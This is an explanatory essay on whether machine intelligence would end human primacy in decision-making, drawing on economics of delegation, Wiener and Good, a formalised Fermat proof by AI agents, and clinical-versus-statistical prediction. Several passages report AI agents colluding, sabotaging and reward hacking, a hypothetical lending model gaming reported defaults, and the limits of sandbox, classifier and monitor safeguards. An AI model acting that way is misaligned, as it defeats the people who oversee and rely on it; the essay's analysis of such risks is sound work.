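# Would the Singularity End Human Primacy in Decision-Making? How Economists and Social Scientists Have Argued About Delegating Judgment to Machines

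## What human primacy in decision-making means, and what would reverse it

The singularity is a hypothesized point at which machines surpass human intelligence and people can no longer foresee how technology will change. Most people know the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who both argued that such machines would soon be far more intelligent than the people who made them.

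The singularity might change who makes decisions. At present people have primacy, meaning that they set the aims, have the final say, and can take back what they delegate. To delegate is to hand a decision, or part of one, to another person or to a machine, and people have always done this a great deal. A shop owner who lets a clerk set prices keeps her primacy as long as she can tell the clerk what the prices are supposed to achieve and can take the job back if she dislikes the result. So the fact that machines make decisions does not show that people have lost primacy. That depends on which part of the decision people have handed over and whether they can take it back.

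### The parts of a decision

Suppose a bank receives an application for a €10,000 loan. Deciding whether to approve it involves several jobs, and different people or machines can do them.

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2016) splits human activities into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome. Its example is a visit to the doctor, but a bank's decision on a loan can be split in much the same way. The data are the applicant's income, debts and payment history. Prediction means using the available data to estimate what is or will be the case, which for the bank is the chance that the applicant will default. Judgment, which has a narrower sense in this literature than in ordinary speech, means working out how much each possible outcome is worth.

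A hypothetical loan shows why prediction and judgment are separate jobs. Suppose a bank earns €1,000 if the loan is repaid and loses €6,000 if the borrower defaults. Lending is then profitable on average when the chance of default is below one in seven, or about 14%. If the bank's directors decide to count the harm a default does to the borrower as a further €3,000 loss, the cut-off drops to 10%. An applicant with a 12% chance of default would now be refused instead of approved, although the prediction has not changed.

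Two more parts of a decision matter to the question of who decides. Somebody or something has to make the choice, which commits the bank to a yes or a no before the action (paying out the money). And somebody has to take responsibility, which means answering to the applicant, the shareholders or a regulator if the choice was bad.

A machine can take over some of these parts without the others. Software can gather the data and predict whether a borrower will default. Once the directors have set the cut-off, it can also make the choice and pay out the money without human involvement, leaving the people at that bank with only judgment and responsibility. Another bank might buy the same software but let a loan officer treat the score as one consideration among several. Both banks could accurately say they use AI in lending, even though they have delegated different parts of the decision.

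Judgment is the disputed part. Gans and his co-authors expected demand for human judgment to rise as prediction got cheaper, though they allowed that some judgment tasks would become prediction tasks. Large language models have since blurred the line between prediction and judgment. Park (2026) points out in *Behavioural feasible set* that older tools gave managers a forecast, whereas a language model gives them a proposed action and a rationale. If the bank asks such a model about the €10,000 application, the model may recommend refusal on the basis of an implicit valuation of defaults that nobody at the bank chose.

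A machine's output can have authority in an organization without the machine being responsible for it. If a bank adopts a rule that no applicant below a certain score gets a loan, the score has force inside the bank. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes machine outputs as gaining authority through an organization's rules, without the machine holding authority in the sense that a human role-holder does. The bank can discipline a loan officer for reckless lending, but withdrawing a scoring model does not hold the model accountable.

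### Formal and real authority

Even with the parts listed, it is unclear whether a manager who signs every loan the software proposes is deciding, though on paper she makes the choice.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists the terms they now use for decision-making power. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, which usually goes to whoever has the information. The paper's examples are about companies rather than computers. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

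Their model has a boss, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who looks for projects. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate finds out with probability $e$. When the boss is informed, she picks her favorite project, worth $B$ to her. When only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favorite, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ (above zero and at most one) measures how well his interests match hers. She accepts, since picking blind could easily turn out worse. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

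$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

The first term covers the projects she really chooses and the second covers those she only signs.

Under this formula, if the loan manager looks properly into one application in ten and the software has the relevant information on nine in ten, her own view settles 10% of cases and the software's proposal settles 81%. In the other 9%, neither has enough information and no loan goes out. If she stops looking altogether, $E$ falls to zero and her payoff becomes $e\alpha B$, which depends only on how often the software has the relevant information and how closely its objective fits hers. She keeps her formal authority, however, since she could still reverse any proposal.

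In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate has his own preferred projects. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, dropped that assumption and found that real authority can still pass to a machine. Their decision-maker has limited attention and many kinds of decision to watch. The paper describes the machine as having real authority over the decisions she does not attend to, because its prediction determines them. She may choose to leave it in charge even of decisions her input would have improved, because her attention is worth more elsewhere.

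The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a loan of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the weighting of the factors secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. That was correct as a description of formal authority, but according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score already counts as a decision under EU data-protection law. It added that the lender generally could not explain the score to the applicant, because it did not have the information. Like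 the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, the lender had the right to decide but was uninformed. The judges were interpreting one article of a regulation and offered no theory of authority, but their ruling followed real authority rather than formal authority.

Someone who approves every proposal may still be in control. The online essay *Rubber stamp errors* distinguishes the powerless rubber stamp, where the agent holds the power, from the powerful one, where the agent never proposes anything unwelcome because the principal might refuse it. The two look identical from outside. A manager who has approved a thousand proposals in a row may have no real power, or the bank may have tuned the software to her earlier refusals and be ready to retune it if she refuses again.

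The two managers differ in what would happen if they refused to approve a recommendation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts human approval as substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it. The paper is about research teams, but its standard applies just as well to banks. Without those powers, the approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may be blamed for outcomes she could not control. A loan manager who has forty seconds per file and cannot see what went into the score is in that position, whatever her job title.

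### Four claims that often travel together

Writing about the singularity tends to run several predictions into one. An essay from the think tank CIRSD manages it within a sentence: machines become more intelligent than humans, they effectively take control of major portions of technology, and technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. Each of those could happen without the next. For decision-making it helps to keep four claims apart:

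- Machines decide better than people.
- Machines make more of the decisions.
- Machines' aims replace human aims.
- People cannot take the decisions back.

Many serious people accept that machines decide better than humans, but that is a claim about quality. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* recalls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman telling a conference of economists in 2017 that he saw little that people can do which computers would not eventually be programmed to do. Even if he was right about lending, a bank that agreed with him could keep its loan officers out of habit or because its customers prefer them. Another bank could automate all its lending with a mediocre model because the model is cheap. The quality of machines' decisions and the share of decisions they make can therefore change separately, and neither change alone ends human primacy. People are still in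 charge of a bank that has handed every loan to an excellent model if its directors decide what the lending is for and could quickly bring the officers back.

The situation is different if the aims change. Suppose the bank wanted sound loans, but its software learned to keep this quarter's reported defaults low by any means, including rolling bad loans over into new ones. The bank's lending would then serve a goal that nobody there chose. This would be an expensive malfunction if the directors noticed and could switch the software off, but a much worse problem if they couldn't.

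People can also lose the ability to take decisions back from machines, even while the machines still serve human aims. Perhaps the bank and its competitors let their loan officers go fifteen years ago, and nobody is left who can assess an applicant without the software. The software may still do what the directors want, but they can no longer choose to stop using it.

EU law now tries to preserve a way to return individual decisions to people. According to the European Parliament's summary of the new consumer credit directive, borrowers should be able to obtain human intervention from the lender whenever automated processing is used in a credit assessment. Member states must apply the rules from 20 November 2026, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2023). How much this right helps borrowers depends on whether the lender still employs anyone who could reach a different decision.

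Human primacy is fully reversed only if the last two claims on the list are both true, so that the machines' aims govern and nobody can correct them. If machines pursue ends of their own but people can still stop them, people can repair the damage. If people cannot do without machines that faithfully serve human ends, their dependence is precarious, but human purposes still govern.

### Power passing to a few people

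People often use "machines taking over" to describe another outcome, in which a small number of people use machines to take control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI takeover and power-concentrating mechanisms as separate challenges. The distinction is worth keeping because in the second case human aims still rule, though not the aims of most people.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that AI agents push organizations in this direction. Human officials seek influence for themselves, whereas a software agent pursues whatever objective someone has configured. The paper concludes that an agent without ambitions is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on, and is therefore not neutral. The argument assumes that the agent pursues the configured objective, so it is of little help with the case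 where machines' aims replace human ones. Where the assumption holds, real authority lies with the person who configured the agent.

Many firms use language models that another company partly controls. Park describes three levels of control over a commercial model. The vendor fixes its values during training, the firm that buys access writes the instructions and arranges the workflow, and the firm's employees type the questions. The firm can change its instructions, its workflow and what its employees ask, but it cannot undo the vendor's training.

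Park gave several models 20 business decisions, each with two options, and tested whether changing the circumstances would change their recommendations. One comparison was of Meta's Llama before and after alignment, the stage of training that steers a model toward values such as honesty and avoiding harm. After alignment, the model was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context justified a change. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude were at least as rigid, though the evidence on them is indirect because outsiders cannot test their pre-alignment versions. The scenarios involved no real managers or money, but the results suggest that a bank that follows such a model's advice has given some authority to people at the vendor, whom it cannot instruct.

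### Economists take up the question

Economists have long studied who should hold the right to decide, both within firms and across whole economies. Some now ask how very capable AI would change the answer. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists decision-making power as one of nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, alongside growth, innovation and income distribution. It defines transformative AI as AI that raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Machines could meet that definition without matching people at everything, so the challenge could arise well before any singularity. *Communications of the ACM* published a version of the agenda in 2026.

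Wladawsky-Berger (2025) sets out two questions under the heading "Concentration of Decision-making and Power". The first is whether AI will be dominated by a single system, a few comparable ones, or a great many with different strengths. The second is how AI will affect concentration in the rest of the economy. Large retailers and manufacturers could pull further ahead of small shops and plants, or AI could spread expertise so widely that competition flourishes.

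*The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft by the same three economists, went further into politics, asking whether economic power might become concentrated in a few companies or countries and how AI could shift political power. It also connected the subject to Friedrich Hayek's argument that economic decisions belong with the people on the spot because the knowledge required is scattered among them. If machines can collect that knowledge, the case for leaving decisions to those people gets weaker. The draft also warned that a centralized system might make more kinds of decisions well while eroding individual liberty, which is a reason to judge such a system by more than the quality of its decisions.

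These questions are mostly about which people and firms will end up making decisions. The possibility of machines' aims replacing human ones falls under a different challenge on the list, safety and alignment, which includes the question of what incentives companies have to build systems that behave as people intend. Neither set of questions, as Wladawsky-Berger gives them, covers whether people could regain control of a decision once they had handed it over.

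## Speed: can people still check machines that think and act faster than they do?

To take back a decision, people have to notice that something is wrong while they can still act. A loan manager can stop a bad loan if she reads the file before the bank pays out. If software approves and pays out a thousand loans before she can read the files, she can only review them afterwards, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

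### Wiener's argument from late criticism

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was replying to a popular belief that a machine made by people must always stay open to their interference. Broken into steps, his argument is roughly this:

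1. Machines already do some tasks far faster than people, even where the machines are no more intelligent.
2. People may need longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine needs to finish doing it.
3. People can prevent a harm only if they see it coming while they can still stop or undo the action.
4. People often give a machine an incomplete account of what they want.
5. So a machine may do great damage in pursuit of the wrong purpose before anyone knows to stop it.

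The conclusion that people would lose control depends on the second premise, because speed alone would not be enough. A calculator multiplies faster than any accountant, but the accountant understands multiplication and can check the answer whenever she likes. Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built eventually, but he saw no reason to think they would do so in less time than the machine takes to run.

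The people in his examples lack information, which an off switch doesn't supply. He compared their position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no signal about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Making bottles is slow by a computer's standards, but the owner's reports are even slower, so he finds out too late.

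The third premise does not apply to every action. Wiener worried most about action "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene, and many actions are neither. A bank can hold every payment overnight so that the manager can check it, but the bank then loses some of the speed for which it bought the software. Where no such delay is possible, Wiener said, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

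### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener used as his main example, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, produces nothing that has not been put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's or are derived from them by rules the programmer wrote.

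Checkers is an awkward example for Samuel. As Wiener described the learning programs, people supplied a list of factors to consider, such as the value of the pieces and how freely they could move. The program then reviewed past games and adjusted the weight of each factor to fit the ones that were won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. People had supplied the factors and the rule for adjusting their weights, but not the final weights or the winning moves. Samuel's claim is therefore right about what caused the moves but wrong about whether people could foresee them. A programmer could trace every move back to rules he had written and still lose the game. An essay in Creative Computing (1977) argued more generally that a program able to diagnose its own failures and change itself can outdo its programmer and surprise him.

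Samuel was on firmer ground in denying that machines have a will, but Wiener's argument didn't need them to have one. Samuel (1981), commenting on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s, quoted Wiener's view then that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity rather than from any independent will. Samuel still agreed with that view, and thought the later Wiener had an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. Yet the bottle factory has no will either. Its overproduction is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, derived by rule from what the owner asked for, and it ruins him because nobody worked out in time what his request would lead to.

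Samuel's reply is weaker for today's language models, because their developers choose the data and the training method but do not write the rules that turn a question into an answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of agents running the company's Claude models produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. The company also describes such agents as prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not want. In a sense, people had put all of this into the models, but they had to run experiments to discover it.

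### A proof that nobody had time to read

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote out a computer-checkable version of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem faster than any person could have read it. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents rewrote a version of his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 450 working days to read them.

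That is a large gap in Wiener's second premise. But the proof is not out of human control. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, started the project. When the agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the work, the project moved to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. After that, his mathematical input was limited to occasional nudges, such as telling the agents that a certain topic sounded like a high priority. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a rerun with 1,000 agents, no Prove2Me and no researcher steering. It took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long, though the agents started with more written help, including 47 lemmas already proved in the first run.

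| Decision | First run (11 days) | Rerun (28.7 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| What to prove | Peng | Anthropic's staff |
| Overall route | A published simplification of Wiles's proof | The classical route, given to the agents in one sentence |
| Main milestones | Mostly the agents, with nudges from Peng | Anthropic's staff, who listed 59 |
| Who works on what | The agents, using a shared graph of open statements | A lead agent with 999 helpers |
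| Whether each step is valid | Lean | Lean |

If each decision is counted separately, the agents made nearly all of them. People kept the choice of aim and, through Lean, a veto over the result. Mathematicians had agreed long before the run on what counts as a valid step, and Lean applies that standard at machine speed to a proof of any length. A person only has to read the statement of the theorem and the three standard axioms on which the proof rests. Anthropic also had a program compare the agents' statement of the theorem with the one already in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. Wiener wanted people to be sure that the purpose in the machine was the purpose they meant, and here they could check it against a statement that other people had written.

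Human checking of the same theorem had been slow and fallible. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took him a year to repair. Nobody was harmed in the meantime, because a wrong proof has no practical effect while people look for the mistake.

No program can certify in advance that approving a loan is right, the way Lean can certify a proof. This is partly because the bank pays out first and learns over the following years whether the borrower repays, and partly because the answer depends on how much the directors mind a default, which they may never have written down. A program can check that the software followed the bank's rules. Whether those rules express what the directors want is Wiener's question again, and there is no library to compare them with.

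Even in the rerun, Lean checked only the mathematics. The agents also ran commands and edited files, and a thousand of them did so too quickly for a person to follow. Martin describes three safeguards: each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access, a classifier vetted every command and edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The sandbox sets a hard limit, but the classifier only judges whether a command looks dangerous, and it can be wrong in ways that Lean's verdict on a proof can't. So people had also delegated much of the checking to something less reliable than a proof checker.

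### Correct without being understood

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a multi-year effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem by more traditional means. He called the agents' work extraordinary but, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. The theorem was already known to be true, and reading a proof in 13 million lines of code gives no new insight into why it is true.

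Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, make a broader complaint of this kind. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object that solving problems was only ever a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". Until now, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new method, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching. If machines produce answers faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians get the answers without the methods. They may also lose the training that teaches people to ask new questions.

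This matters for human primacy because people need understanding to choose aims. A mathematician can use Lean to check that a theorem is true, but not to decide whether it was worth proving or what to try next. If researchers in a field kept their checkers but lost their understanding, they could still reject results, but they would know less and less what to ask for.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the complaint will look weaker over time. In one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that standards of proof and understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages that no single mathematician could fully absorb. He writes that it might take a village of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and he does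 not see that as necessarily a fault. His precedent addresses size better than pace, because the classification took decades and the people who wrote it understood their own parts. The medalists worry that new results will arrive before mathematicians have had time to understand the previous ones.

Anthropic takes a position between the two. It says formal proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up, but does not think they should replace explanations that people can follow.

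### Machines that design better machines

Wiener's machines were fast but stayed roughly as capable as their makers had left them, apart from what they learned at their task. I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing, considered what would happen if the machines also improved the machines. His argument of 1965, quoted at length on the reading site Bookmate, goes as follows:

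1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

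Nothing in the first four steps implies that people lose control. They show at most that machines would become better than people at thinking. Only the proviso at the end concerns control. Good seems to have been hopeful about it, since he also wrote, in a line collected at organism.earth, that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. In an earlier version, Good (1962) wanted a single machine under United Nations control and guessed that it would arrive in 1978.

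Vernor Vinge dropped the hopeful proviso. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reasoned along these lines:

1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades and will go on doing so.
2. On that trend, people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.
3. People compete with one another, so somebody will create it, whatever others would prefer.
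4. Once minds greater than human ones drive progress, it will go too fast for people to follow or direct.
5. So the human era will end shortly afterwards.

The argument depends most on its third premise, competition. Without it, people who saw the danger could decline to build the machine, or build it slowly. The fourth premise extends Wiener's point from a single machine to technology as a whole. Vinge thought people could decide only how the process starts, and compared them to someone who sets off an avalanche. One of his routes to superhuman intelligence fits his conclusion less well. He thought that links between computers and their users might become so close that the users would count as superhuman, in which case at least some people would still be deciding.

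### What economists doubted

Good's third step hides an assumption. A better machine can design a still better one, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Let $A$ stand for how capable the machines are, and suppose that they do all the research on their own successors:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+\phi}$$

If $\phi$ is zero, capability grows at a steady percentage rate, as economies have done for a long time. If $\phi$ is negative, ideas get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, and growth slows. Capability explodes in the mathematical sense only if $\phi$ is positive, in which case $A$ goes to infinity at time $1/(\phi A_0^{\phi})$, where $A_0$ is the starting level. We can't tell from Good's argument which case we are in.

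Philippe Aghion, co-author of the model of formal and real authority, used equations of this kind in work on AI and growth with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in 2017. The three economists also stressed a second obstacle, which is that production needs many different tasks and some of them may resist automation. Suppose a bank's lending depends on scoring by software ($m$) and checking by people ($h$), and that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other:

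$$Y = \frac{2}{1/m + 1/h}$$

With $m$ and $h$ both at 1, output is 1. If the software becomes ten times as productive, output rises only to about 1.8, and infinitely good software would take it no higher than 2. The human checks have become a bottleneck. Across a whole economy, growth would depend on the essential tasks that improve slowly, however brilliant machines became at the rest. (The economist Pascual Restrepo has since used bottlenecks to ask what human work would be worth.)

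I. J. Good's critics can fairly use this against his timetable, but it is less reassuring about human control than people sometimes assume. As long as the law or the directors insist on the human check, the bank can't do without the people who do it. But a rival that drops the check and lets software do both jobs gets ten times the output instead of 1.8 times, so the better the software, the more output a bank gives up by keeping people involved. Aghion and his co-authors also found that an explosion becomes possible again if machines take over every task in research.

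William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his complaint that macroeconomists had written plenty about robots but remarkably little about the Singularity. In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus worked out which trends to expect if one were coming. Consumers would shift their spending toward information goods as these got cheaper, productivity growth would speed up, and the economy would use more capital per unit of output. The owners of capital would take a rising share of income, and computers and software would make up a rising share of capital. He found only the last two trends in the data, and even those were moving so slowly that a singularity looked a century or so away.

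Wim Naudé, an economist who has surveyed this literature, gave more practical reasons for doubt. In *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake* (2019), he described the AI of the time as narrow, with "the intelligence of an abacus", and unlikely to lead to general intelligence. He cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks on how much special preparation engineers had to do for each new problem. He also thought that AI innovation was slowing and that firms were slow to adopt AI because it was complex and expensive. Three years later he still called the Singularity science fiction, though he wanted economists to study it.

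Several of these objections no longer hold. The model that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem was general-purpose, and the proof draws on algebra, geometry, harmonic analysis and number theory. The first run did need special preparation, since it failed until the agents had Prove2Me, but a rerun three months later succeeded with a shared database and ordinary programming tools. The expected slowdown did not happen either. Slow adoption is a better objection, because formalizing a theorem doesn't test whether a bank would reorganize its lending department to use such machines. The bottleneck argument also still holds for the economy as a whole, because it doesn't assume that machines lack intelligence.

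Nordhaus's tests have a different weakness. They use figures for the whole economy, and an AI company could automate most of its own research well before those figures moved. Anyone relying on them would get accurate information late, like the owner of the bottle factory.

### The forecasts of 2026

Good's date passed in 1978 and Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, so there is reason to be wary of the next date. Recent forecasters at least have more to measure. The AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario, "AI 2027", in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, judged that progress on the things they could quantify was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. By August, the group's timelines had shortened only slightly, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo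 and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Then METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

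They reached similar dates by several methods, from early 2027 to the middle of 2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Others rely on what employees say about how much AI helps them. Still, the estimate is hard to square with the view that bottlenecks will hold back AI research in particular, because it covers the overall pace of progress and so already reflects any bottlenecks the company has, such as scarce computing power.

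If the forecast is even roughly right, machines are about to take over work that no proof checker can verify. One quantity the forecasters extrapolate is research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. No program can certify that such a choice is correct, or confirm that a new model has the goals its makers intended. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to solve the second problem in time. They call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a slower pace, followed by an international agreement. That would answer Wiener's concern fairly directly, since it would give people time to understand one generation of machines before those machines built the next. But it would also require companies, and then countries, to stop competing for a while, and Vinge didn't think they would.

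## Accuracy: when a formula or a machine decides better than an expert

A slow human check is worth the delay only if the person catches mistakes that the machine would have made. If a loan manager makes worse decisions than the software, holding up a thousand payments until she has read the files makes the bank's lending worse. Psychologists compared experts with mechanical rules long before banks had lending software, and the early rules were simple enough to work out on paper.

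These comparisons test the rule alone against the expert alone. People who see a machine's advice before they decide are a separate case, because they may follow it too readily or ignore it.

### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared two ways of making predictions about people from test scores and background facts already collected in a file. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the file and forms an opinion, while in statistical prediction somebody applies a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum of the scores. Meehl gathered about twenty studies that had tried both methods and checked the predictions against what happened, such as whether people finished their training or went back to prison. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

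The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, wrote that critics had had 25 years to find experts who beat a rule using the same information, and had failed. William Grove and four colleagues got a less one-sided result in a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how they did the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were in 6% to 16%. In the rest it made little difference, which still favors the rule because it costs almost nothing to apply. More experience didn't close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

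Dawes tested how well the admissions committee in his own department at the University of Oregon predicted the ratings that professors later gave graduate students. He measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 if predictions and outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The committee did poorly, with a correlation of 0.19, though that figure is shaky because a change in its rating scale left only 23 students to compare. A formula that gave equal weight to entrance-exam scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. A dean who saw similar figures was unimpressed by both methods and wrote that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the rest, when much of a young person's career may depend on chance.

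### Why a crude rule can win

A rule can outperform experts who know their subject, because experts don't apply their knowledge consistently. The hypothetical bank, with its original cut-off of about a 14% chance of default, might have 100 applicants with a 12% chance of default, each worth €160 to the bank on average, and 100 with a 17% chance, each of whom would cost it €190. Its loan officer judges both groups correctly on average, but her estimates are four percentage points too low on good days and four too high on bad days. She sees half of each group on each kind of day.

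| | Safer applicants (12%) | Riskier applicants (17%) | Bank's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer on good days | Estimates 8%, lends | Estimates 13%, lends | −€1,500 |
| Officer on bad days | Estimates 16%, refuses | Estimates 21%, refuses | €0 |
| Rule that is always one point too high | Estimates 13%, lends | Estimates 18%, refuses | +€16,000 |

The lender approves every applicant on good days and rejects them all on bad days. The rule gives the right decision for every applicant, even though each of its estimates is slightly off.

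Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of inconsistency *noise* in their 2021 book of that name. They define it as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same, and distinguish it from bias, which is error in a consistent direction:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

The officer has no bias, but her noise gives her an average squared error of 16. The rule's bias puts it off by one point every time, so its squared error is 1. Noise also occurs between people. The book describes an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case.

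Consistency doesn't help if the rule is badly wrong. A rule that always came out four points too high would have the same squared error as the officer, but it would refuse all of these applicants every day, while she lends to some of the safer ones.

If the officer's moods are the problem, a formula that copied her habits without the moods should beat her. Psychologists built such copies by fitting a formula to an expert's past judgments, without using any data on how the cases turned out. In one study that Dawes describes, students at the University of Illinois guessed other students' grades from ten facts about them, and the formula fitted to each guesser's judgments predicted the grades better than the guesser did.

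Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested whether the copies had captured the expert's good sense about which facts matter most. They chose the weights at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. The table gives the correlations with actual outcomes.

| Outcome | People | Formulas copying them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, psychologists predicting | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
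| Illinois grades, Illinois students predicting | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon students predicting | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon faculty ratings, admissions committee predicting | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the copies or better, and equal weights beat both, because changing the weights changes the ranking less than one would expect. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated scores on the same scale, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still have a correlation of 0.8. So a formula doesn't need exactly the right weights, as long as it counts every relevant fact in the right direction for every applicant.

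Real loan officers had the same trouble. In a 1976 study, 43 of them looked at the accounts of 60 firms and tried to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They got 74% right on average. Using only the ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities, they would have got 80% right, and only nine officers did better than that.

Experts were still needed, because somebody had to know that assets and liabilities were worth looking at. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and then rated how severe each case was. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing "what to look for" but bad at combining what they find, so he left the choice of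 features to them.

### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan extended the comparison to a higher-stakes decision, in which a US judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail after an arrest. New York law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court, so the decision was unusually close to a pure prediction.

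The researchers had records of more than 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released had failed to appear. The researchers trained an algorithm that adds up many small branching rules, each correcting some of the errors left by the ones before. The algorithm used the current charge and the defendant's record and age, but not his race. The researchers tested it on cases it had not been trained on.

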